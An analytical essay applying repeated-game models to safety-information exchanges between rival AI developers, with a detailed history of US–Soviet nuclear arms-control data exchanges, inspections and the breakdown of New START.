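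Other recent work studies how much the risks rivals take depend on what they can see of one another. Ding places Biais, Landier and Vives's *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026) and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) in this group. These models treat visibility as fixed, while in Ding's the developer decides what its rival sees. Ding's model is more useful for judging a disclosure because the decision itself carries information.

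### Which kinds of openness speed up a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom wrote that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably beneficial. He thought openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race closer, because followers would catch up and the leader would have less time for precautions. Askell and colleagues cite research on continuing technology races that similarly suggests a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger.

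The Mythos announcement fell into several of Bostrom's categories at once, since it shared a safety finding, described a capability and stated a goal. A developer that wanted the benefits of sharing the safety finding while revealing less about capability could have published the flaws and the fixes but left out the benchmark scores. Rivals would still have inferred that the model was strong, as they do in Ding's game, but they would have been less certain how strong it was and whether it was equally good at anything else.

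A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares discoveries that help it in harmless fields. Neither side needs an outside enforcer as long as both prefer the bargain to a race. This is harder with AI because the same general model may write software, design drugs and find security flaws, so a leader may have few discoveries it can share without helping the laggard in the field it agreed to avoid.

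Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that keeping knowledge secret can interfere with building trust. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the finding could be harmful if it persuaded teams to adopt a culture of secrecy.

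## What keeps rivals sharing after the first exchange?

A disclosure that an exploiter would lose too much by imitating is good evidence about the sender only at the time it is made, because the sender's leaders and its position in the race may change. A company that willingly exchanged reports about misbehaving chatbots may hesitate to do so once its models do much of its research. Rivals that want to rely on one another therefore need to keep sharing information, and each needs a reason to continue.

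### Ways to cheat

Suppose two developers agree to tell each other every six months about security breaches, near misses and harmful behaviour by their models. Either could defect in four ways.

| Form of defection | What the defector gains | How its rival might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding its own incidents while reading the other side's | Free lessons and a cleaner reputation | A leak, a whistleblower or a complaint from someone the incident harmed |
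| Reporting late or vaguely | Time to use a lead or to fix the problem quietly | A fuller account that appears later |
| Using what it receives to compete | A better product, or a sales pitch against the sender | Suspicious timing, which seldom proves anything |
| Passing the information on | Favour with an ally, a customer or a government | Small differences planted in each recipient's copy |

Vague reporting is hard to distinguish from caution, as the differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report showed. Misuse is even harder to prove, because a company that reads about a rival's failure, fixes the same flaw in its own model and then sells a more reliable product has used the information for its intended purpose.

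### When the threat of losing the exchange is enough

Even an exploitative developer may keep sharing if cheating would end an exchange that it values. In the payoff table above, such a developer gets 6 for exploiting a cooperating rival, 4 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. How it weighs present against future payoffs depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. If both developers follow a grim trigger, they share until one of them defects, and then never share again.

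An exploiter that always shares gets 4 in every period, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) today. One that defects gets 6 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. An exploiter that values the next period at 40% or more of this one will share, although it would defect if the two met only once.

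This is an example of the folk theorem. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general version in 1986, showing that if players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. But never sharing is also an equilibrium, so repeated dealings make sharing possible and don't guarantee it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies the same reasoning to the pace of research. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At moderate levels of danger, a grim trigger can hold both firms to the pace of safety research if and only if each would earn more that way than by racing. If racing is more profitable, the threat of a future race can't slow them down, because they already prefer to race.

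### How likely the cheat is to be caught

The figure of 0.4 assumes that a developer notices every defection at once. Now let it notice each one with probability *d*. An exploiter that withholds a report gains 2 immediately. With probability *d* the exchange ends, which costs the exploiter 3 in every later period, or 3δ/(1 − δ) in today's terms. It keeps sharing if

2 ≤ 3*d*δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3*d*).

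| Chance of noticing a defection in each period | Lowest discount factor at which an exploiter shares |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.93 |

The required patience also depends on how much a developer could gain by cheating. If a new model raised the payoff from exploitation from 6 to 9, the threshold at a 20% chance of detection would rise from 0.77 to 0.89. An exchange that had worked for years could then fail even if the people running it had not changed.

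Developers can hide a lot from one another because their best models are often internal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case in which each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay in seeing each other's progress is short enough. A firm that races in secret keeps its lead after its rival finds out, and a longer delay gives it a bigger lead. The paper gives METR as an example of an embedded evaluator that could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

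Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can each stop development for good, but fear that the other might never stop. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. When news travels slowly, waiting for confirmation is dangerous, so the firms may be willing to stop together on a known date. Somewhat faster news makes waiting safer, which undermines the joint stop. When news travels faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow.

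In one example, if the model's unit of time is taken as a year, continued racing would bring disaster after a year on average. Each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. A joint stop is possible if news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. If news takes between 7 and 28 months, the firms always race until disaster. Below 7 months, both firms racing until disaster is no longer stable, because either would gain by stopping first. They may still fail to stop, and in the model this becomes unlikely only as trust grows. The exact figures matter less than the middle range, where better monitoring gives each side just enough information to make waiting attractive.

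### When the race may end

The calculations so far assume that the developers will always meet again. But one of them might gain such a large lead that it no longer needs the others. If there is a 20% chance of this in each period, a developer that would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.9 should use 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is below 0.77, the threshold when the chance of detection is 20%, so sharing collapses. If the chance of such a lead is 5%, the discount factor is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and sharing survives. Sharing collapses when the chance of such a lead exceeds about 14.5% per period.

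This assumes the ending is equally good or bad for a developer whether or not it has been sharing. In practice, a developer that withholds information is probably more likely to gain the lead, which adds to the temptation to withhold.

Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the case for a definite endpoint to AI development was speculative, and that developers might instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that kind of race, future payoffs still matter, and rivals can keep punishing one another for defecting.

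METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the exchanges will end. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

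Sharing could survive a 1.4-fold increase in the pace of progress but not a doubling. Assume that the race ends after some unknown amount of technical progress, and that at the old pace it had a 10% chance of ending in any six months. The adjusted discount factor was then 0.81, above the 0.77 needed to sustain sharing. At 1.4 times the old pace, it falls to about 0.78, which is just enough. At twice the old pace, the chance of the race ending in any six months rises to 19%, the discount factor falls to 0.73, and sharing collapses.

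The developers could respond by exchanging reports more often. If they reported every three months instead of every six, the chance of the race ending between reports would return to 10% and the adjusted discount factor would be about 0.85. Sharing would be safe again, provided each quarterly exchange was as likely to expose a cheat as each half-yearly one.

Greater danger could also strengthen the exchange. If an unrestrained race seemed likely enough to end in disaster, the payoff from mutual defection might fall from 1 to 0. The threshold would then drop from 0.77 to 0.71, and sharing would survive even at the doubled pace. The expected outcome of the race therefore matters as much as its expected timing, since developers have less reason to share if they expect a prize for the winner than if they expect a shared catastrophe.

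Compounding acceleration would be harder to cope with. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress probably means AI has sped up researchers' own work about tenfold, because computing power limits the rest. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

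If two exploitative developers both knew the date after which the chance of an ending would stay above 14.5%, neither would share after that date. Sharing in the last exchange before it would therefore earn no later cooperation, so they would defect then too, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier exchange back to the present. Uncertainty about the date weakens this reasoning. It doesn't apply to two trustworthy developers that are sure of each other, since each gets 4 from sharing and only 3 from cheating even in the final exchange.

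### Mistakes and forgiveness

A developer may fail to report an incident without cheating. Its monitoring may miss the incident, its engineers may consider it too minor to report, or its lawyers may delay the report. Schemes that punish non-reporting therefore risk punishing honest lapses. Under a grim trigger, a rival would respond to one such lapse by ending the exchange permanently.

Tit for tat is more forgiving. A player using this strategy cooperates first and then copies whatever the other side did last. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and it won. But it works badly when players make mistakes. If one developer fails to report by mistake, the other withholds its next report, the first then withholds in return, and they keep alternating. While this lasts, an exploitative developer alternates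 between payoffs of 6 and −1, for an average of 2.5. A trustworthy one alternates between 3 and −1, for an average of 1, which is no better than not sharing.

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous version of tit-for-tat that sometimes lets a defection pass. A developer can be quite generous if it notices every missing report. An exploiter gains 2 by withholding once, but if its rival retaliates, it gets −1 instead of 4 in the next period, a loss of 5. At a discount factor of 0.855, retaliating at least 47% of the time is enough to deter withholding. The rival can therefore overlook about half of all missing reports, whatever their cause, without making cheating worthwhile.

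Edward Green and Robert Porter proposed another remedy in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms in a cartel can see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price might mean that a firm cheated or just that demand was weak. The firms respond to a low price by competing hard for a fixed time and then return to cooperation.

The equivalent for AI developers would be to suspend the exchange temporarily. Suppose an honest developer appears to withhold something in 5% of periods and a cheat appears to in 25%. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no foreseeable end to the race, a six-period suspension is enough to deter cheating. The arrangement is then worth about the same as a steady payoff of 3.5 per period, compared with 3.1 if the first suspicion ended it permanently.

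Every suspension in this example follows an honest mistake, because the threat of suspension deters all cheating. The developers would know this but would still have to carry out the suspension, because they would gain by cheating if they always forgave. If they exchanged information every six months, the suspension would last three years, which could be longer than the rest of the race. Monthly exchanges with the same error rates would need a suspension of only five months.

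*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the study mentioned above, also found that an opponent's unsafe choice in one round was the most reliable predictor of a player's unsafe choice in the next. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, after the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. In their evolutionary model of the game, with its standard settings, a strategy that began safely and then responded to its opponent did best only when unsafe development carried the highest risk. At the middle level of risk, the most successful strategy began unsafely and then responded. Opening cooperatively, as tit for tat does, may therefore be the best strategy only when the danger is high.

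### Building up from small exchanges

Kydd's two-round game, described above, cannot help developers that give each other less than about a 27% chance of being trustworthy, but a game with more rounds can. In the two-round game, an exploiter that cooperates at first can then betray its rival over everything that remains, so the first round has to be large enough to tempt it to betray early and reveal itself. If the developers divide the remainder into many small exchanges, the exploiter can never take much at once, so a smaller first round is enough to tempt it.

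Suppose the payoffs are the same, but each developer gives the other only a 10% chance of being trustworthy. They put 14% of the stakes into the first exchange and split the rest equally over ten more. An exploiter does slightly better by cheating immediately than by waiting, and a trustworthy developer does slightly better by cooperating than by holding back. Most such pairs will still fail because 90% of rivals are exploitative, but two trustworthy developers will recognize each other. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Joel Watson proved a similar result for open-ended partnerships. If partners start with low stakes and raise them over time, trustworthy ones can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

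Businesses use the same method when they place a trial order with an unfamiliar supplier. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models buyers that test suppliers in developing countries this way before trusting them with a large project. A disappointed buyer can look for another supplier, but a frontier developer can't replace its rivals, so a failed trial leaves it facing the same company with less trust than before.

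Laboratory experiments support gradual increases, though mostly among people who have something to gain by cooperating. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), groups succeeded only if every member contributed. Groups whose required contributions rose slowly cooperated better at high stakes than groups that started at high stakes or jumped to them from a low level. In *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how much money was at stake each time. Pairs did best when most of the money, but not all of it, was in the second game. Starting small helps people cooperate, but as in Kydd's game, a small first round is a weak test of whether a partner can be trusted.

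Someone still has to go first when neither side is sharing. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites a response. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the other side doesn't respond, and takes larger ones if the other side reciprocates. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself. Osgood called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. Svenn Lindskold's 1978 review of laboratory studies found support for most of its elements.

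A developer in the example risks little by sharing in small steps. It loses 0.1 each time it shares 5% of what is at stake and gets nothing back, or 0.3 after three unanswered steps, whereas full cooperation would be worth 3 more than mutual defection in every period. OpenAI's publication of its pretraining record and Anthropic's reply in kind resembled the first two steps of such a sequence, although neither company had committed to a third.

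### What a long record of sharing reveals

The more reliably an exchange gets exploiters to share, the less rivals can learn from it about which developers are exploiters. At a discount factor of 0.855 and a 20% chance of detection, both types of developer share in every period. Because of this pooling, a rival that began with even odds that the sender was trustworthy should still have even odds after ten years of punctual reports. The rival has good evidence that the arrangement works under present conditions, but little evidence of what the sender would do if those conditions changed.

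*A Theory of Credibility* (Joel Sobel, 1985) describes an informant who might be a friend or an enemy of the person receiving the reports. An enemy can gain by telling the truth while little is at stake, so that the recipient believes its lie when the stakes are high. An AI developer might likewise report minor incidents faithfully for years, then conceal the one that showed it was about to pull ahead.

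Rivals can learn more about each other's intentions when the threat of punishment is weak. A developer that discloses an incident nobody else could have discovered gives up a safe opportunity to cheat, which an exploitative developer would be less likely to do. But the rival must be confident that the incident would otherwise have stayed secret, which is hard to establish afterwards. An evaluator with access to the developer's records could sometimes confirm it.

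Better monitoring therefore prevents defections, but it also removes the occasions on which a trustworthy developer could distinguish itself from an untrustworthy one. This hardly matters for two companies that expect to compete for decades, because they need each other to behave well more than they need each other to be trustworthy. It matters a great deal if one company may soon be strong enough to ignore the other.

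### More than two developers

A larger group gives each member more to lose if sharing ends. Suppose that sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and raises every other member's by 1. If everyone shares, each member of a group of three gains 2 and loses 2 per period, so none has a reason to take part. The net gain per period is 2 for each member of a group of five and 8 in a group of eleven. If the group always catches a member who withholds and then breaks up, five members will share at a discount factor of 0.5 or more, and eleven at 0.2 or more.

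A silent member is usually harder to notice in a larger group. If the group of eleven catches a silent member only 10% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.71. Anonymous reporting protects senders from embarrassment but makes silence even harder to detect, because members can't tell who has contributed. A trusted intermediary could remove the names from reports and still tell the group which members had sent nothing. It would also have to judge whether the reports were useful, since a free-rider could otherwise meet its obligation with trivial ones.

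The threat to dissolve a large group is also hard to believe, because ten honest members would be punishing themselves for one member's conduct. A threat to exclude the offender is more credible, but exclusion works only for information the group can keep to itself. A free-rider can read published safety research whether or not it belongs to the group. Exclusion also deprives the others of the offender's reports, and may leave a capable developer less informed about dangers that threaten everyone.

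*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the two-player race game to more than two companies and compares people with leading language models. The models' policies were more extreme. If developers let AI agents decide what to share, the agents may not reciprocate and forgive as people do.

Developers outside the group can weaken it without cheating anyone. If an outsider gains customers while the members are being careful, the members' payoff from cooperating might fall from 4 to 3. With the other payoffs unchanged and a 20% chance of detecting cheating, the discount factor needed to sustain sharing rises from 0.77 to 0.88, so members with a discount factor of 0.855 stop sharing. The members could invite the outsider to join, starting with small exchanges, but it may prefer to stay out if it already benefits from their caution.

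## What did arms-control data exchanges achieve?

Few rivals have exchanged information for as long as the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, which told each other about their nuclear weapons for decades. At first the Soviet Union would not say how many it had. By the 2010s each side let the other's inspectors count the warheads on its missiles.

### From American estimates to Soviet figures

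The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. A Soviet participant later told the broadcaster WGBH that the talks were difficult. The Soviet delegation would not supply figures for its forces, so both sides used American ones. American participants recalled that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in his delegation.

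In 1972, the first agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers. Neither government had to trust the other's figures, because satellites could photograph missile silos. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough to check one.

In SALT II, signed in June 1979, Moscow supplied figures for its own strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists has a copy of the memorandum in which the two governments agreed on how many of these weapons each had on 1 November 1978. The table gives the memorandum's main entries and their totals.

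| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The treaty would eventually have limited each side to 2,250 launchers and bombers, so by its own figures Moscow would have had to give up 254. Strobe Talbott's *Endgame* (1979) recounts that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, told the Americans they had just repealed four centuries of Russian history.

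The SALT II data memorandum taught Washington little about Soviet forces, because American intelligence already had good counts of most of the weapons it listed. It was valuable because Moscow had officially stated specific numbers, which Washington could later compare with satellite observations. The Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

### Declarations that inspectors could test

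The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which were hard to track by satellite. Each side therefore listed its missiles, launchers and the sites that held them, then let inspectors visit the sites and watch the missiles being destroyed. According to Brookings (2016), the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles in three years.

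START I, signed in 1991, extended detailed declarations and inspections to long-range weapons. It counted each launcher as carrying a fixed number of warheads, so the launcher count gave an upper limit on warheads but not necessarily the true number. Its successor, New START, limited deployed warheads directly and allowed inspections to check them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

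New START, which came into force on 5 February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each government had 45 days to declare its forces and then updated the figures every six months. Between updates, the governments notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. They also exchanged telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during test flights.

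New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that both used all 18 in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications over the treaty's first ten years, or about six notifications a day.

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered. The inspectors could then count the warheads without learning how they were designed.

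### Why an enemy's declaration is useful

A country can learn from an enemy's declaration of how many warheads each missile carries without trusting the enemy. If inspectors found three warheads on a missile declared to carry one, they would know the declaration was false. Without a declaration, they would learn almost nothing about compliance from finding three, because a country could divide its 1,550 warheads among its missiles as it liked.

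Repeated random inspections are likely to expose a large lie. If a fifth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it declared, inspecting one missile at random would have a 20% chance of revealing the lie. New START allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and ten independent checks would have an 89% chance. In the repeated exchange described earlier, when the chance of detection in each period rises from 20% to 89%, the minimum discount factor that deters an exploiter falls from 0.77 to 0.43.

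Notifications make lying even harder. When a country reports that it has moved a missile from one base to another, the other side can check both bases by satellite. A false declaration has to remain consistent with thousands of these notifications and with whatever else the other side can observe.

Detection deters cheating only if violators face consequences. In a paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), sceptics of arms control argue that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The last years of the INF Treaty give this argument some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

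### What false declarations got away with

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union took part from 1987 while running a huge secret weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

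Soviet officials also gave a false account of an anthrax outbreak that had killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States, where some leading scientists found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Outsiders were able to refute this specific account, but only once they could visit the city, more than a decade after the outbreak.

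The INF Treaty had a different weakness. It covered the SS-23, a short-range Soviet missile, and Moscow declared and destroyed 239 of them. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that its army had SS-23s, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow said it had handed these missiles over before signing the treaty. American officials accused it of bad faith for not mentioning them during the negotiations.

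The Soviet declaration may have been literally accurate, since the missiles belonged to other armies. Inspectors could not have found them, because they had no right to search East German bases. Inspections are much better for checking the items in a declaration than for finding omissions.

Insiders often revealed what inspectors had missed. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. A new East German government disclosed the SS-23 missiles. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors discovered hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family dispute. Brundage's proposal to pay whistleblowers at AI companies would address the same weakness in inspections.

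### How New START broke down

The two governments stopped on-site inspections around the start of April 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, but they kept exchanging data, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports that the total number of notifications had reached 23,609 by 7 April 2022. In the latest data exchange at that point, Russia had declared 1,474 deployed warheads and the United States 1,515.

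Inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia temporarily exempted its facilities from them, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he said Russia would resume participating only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to involve Britain and France.

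Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. In June 2023, the State Department said Russia had failed to provide the update due in March, Inside Defense reported. The United States responded by withholding its own information. In May, it had published its overall totals and urged Russia to do the same, but Russia did not.

The American response resembled tit for tat, but it did not get Russia to resume sharing. Russia had stopped in order to put pressure on the United States over a war, and was willing to lose American data to do so. The calculations in the previous section assume that each side values the exchange for its own sake, so they do not cover a rival that uses it as leverage in a larger dispute.

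Without Russian data, American assessments became vaguer. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024, and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgement relied on satellites and other intelligence. Before the suspension, Russia declared an exact figure, which American inspectors had the right to check.

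New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, told an audience in Washington that he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL.

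Russia's offer had some value as a signal, but not much. Satellites would probably have revealed a large build-up, but they could not have shown how many warheads were inside missiles. An analyst writing for the Russian International Affairs Council observed that, without inspections or data, the treaty had already become a good-faith promise to respect its limits.

No new exchange had replaced New START by early December 2026. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it had no timetable. In a small sign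 of movement, President Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it negotiates. But China gave up little by leaving out the demand and can easily restore it.

Losing information about each other's arsenals may matter as much as losing the limits on them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded their missiles and bombers to the maximum. It considers that unlikely, but expects each country's planners to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they know less about the other side.

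### When openness helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that states have made so few arms-control agreements because a rival that can see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to attack more effectively. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival look wherever it wanted.

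The model has two states, one that may arm and one that monitors it. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state prefers to attack or build up its own weapons. For example, if the first state gains 6 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60%. In this example, the monitoring state can detect cheating only through inspections, and would lose 4 by attacking without inside information.

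If inspections add to the value of an attack in proportion to their chance of detecting cheating, up to 5 when detection is certain, attacking becomes worthwhile when that chance exceeds 80%. Any chance between 60% and 80% therefore suits both sides, because it deters cheating without making an attack worthwhile. If the maximum is 8 instead, attacking becomes worthwhile above 50%. No level is then both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, so the states can't reach a deal even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

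Some agreements avoid the problem because the monitoring state can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections for any limits on land and air forces.

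Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. The head of its navy ministry worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that France would see that Britain could not keep its promise to help defend France against Germany. Openness can therefore harm an honest state by weakening its friends' confidence as well as by helping its enemies.

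Iraq shows how badly outsiders can misread a refusal. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The most sensitive sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials nevertheless took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman think this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

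Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings make the Iraqi case fairly persuasive, as British cabinet papers do for the interwar case. How often the trade-off was decisive is less clear. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that their cases were important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics or to America's wish to keep its nuclear superiority.

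### Inspecting less, or behind a cover

The INF negotiators eased the trade-off by narrowing the inspections. The United States had first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which would have let each side inspect almost any missile-related facility. American officials eventually realised they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial methods.

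They then proposed close monitoring of a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made at the same site. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but in Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections only need to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The covers on New START's warheads also protected technical details while letting inspectors verify compliance.

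A neutral inspector can also help by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides must believe that the inspector is impartial and that the other side cannot use it to spy. The CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might doubt this, and it probably made later assurances of neutrality harder to believe.

Some researchers are looking for alternatives to on-site inspections. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which states would use government or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and bombers. This would expose less than inspections do, but satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

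Better technology cannot produce an agreement that governments don't want. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and finds that they currently are not. The unanswered Russian offer is consistent with this, since the two sides never got as far as discussing inspections.

### Did the exchanges build trust or depend on it?

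President Reagan summed up the INF Treaty with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) ask whether verification is a substitute for trust, needed only because the parties have none, or whether states accept intrusive inspections only once they have some trust in each other, since inspections make them vulnerable.

Wheeler and colleagues favour the second explanation for the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s, American hardliners assumed that the Soviet Union would cheat, and read even good behaviour as an attempt to look trustworthy. On that assumption, no inspection could increase trust, because a clean result only meant that the cheating was better hidden. Wheeler and colleagues argue that the deadlock broke because Mikhail Gorbachev came to trust Reagan, starting with their meeting in Geneva in November 1985. They consider this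 change necessary for the treaty, but not sufficient.

Coe and Vaynman explain the same Soviet reversal differently. They cite memoirs and Politburo records in which Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would not weaken the country.

The two explanations are compatible. A leader asked to admit inspectors has to judge both what the inspectors will learn and what their government will do with it. Limiting inspections restricts what they can learn, and trust eases the worry about how their government will use it. In the example above, if the rival had other reasons not to attack, it would take more transparency to make attacking attractive, which would leave more room for a deal.

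Kydd (2000) interprets Gorbachev's policies as costly signals, meaning actions that an untrustworthy state would have been less willing to take. The Soviet concessions differ greatly by that standard. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but an aggressive Soviet Union could have accepted these unequal cuts because its long-range missiles could hit many of the same targets.

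In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops and to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. An aggressive state would have found this much harder to do, since it would have needed tanks to invade Western Europe. The next year he let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army, giving up the territory from which an invasion would have started.

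Many American officials were slow to believe Gorbachev's signals. In January 1989, after the INF Treaty and the promised troop cuts, the incoming national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, warned that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Bowen (2021) treats this as a general problem in *Getting Your Message Across*, because a signal affects relations only if the policymakers who receive it believe it.

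Critics of Kydd's reading also doubt that the concessions revealed good intentions. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasised economic decline, which made the Soviet Union's military and empire too expensive to keep. An aggressive leader might have retreated for the same reason, planning to return when the country recovered. If so, Western governments were right to feel safer because the Soviet Union had become less able to attack, but they had not learned its intentions.

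Offensive realists object more broadly that states must always assume the worst about one another. Yoder and Haynes (2020) contrast this with the view that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal costly enough to be believed but not too costly to risk. The end of the Cold War counts against the strongest form of offensive realism, because Western governments eventually changed their minds about Soviet intentions. But this took about four years and some enormous concessions, so finding such a signal was not easy.

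Other agreements did not require a leader like Gorbachev. An analysis of a wider range of cases in War on the Rocks found that states can reach arms-control agreements in tense periods as well as in calm ones. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval within a country, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

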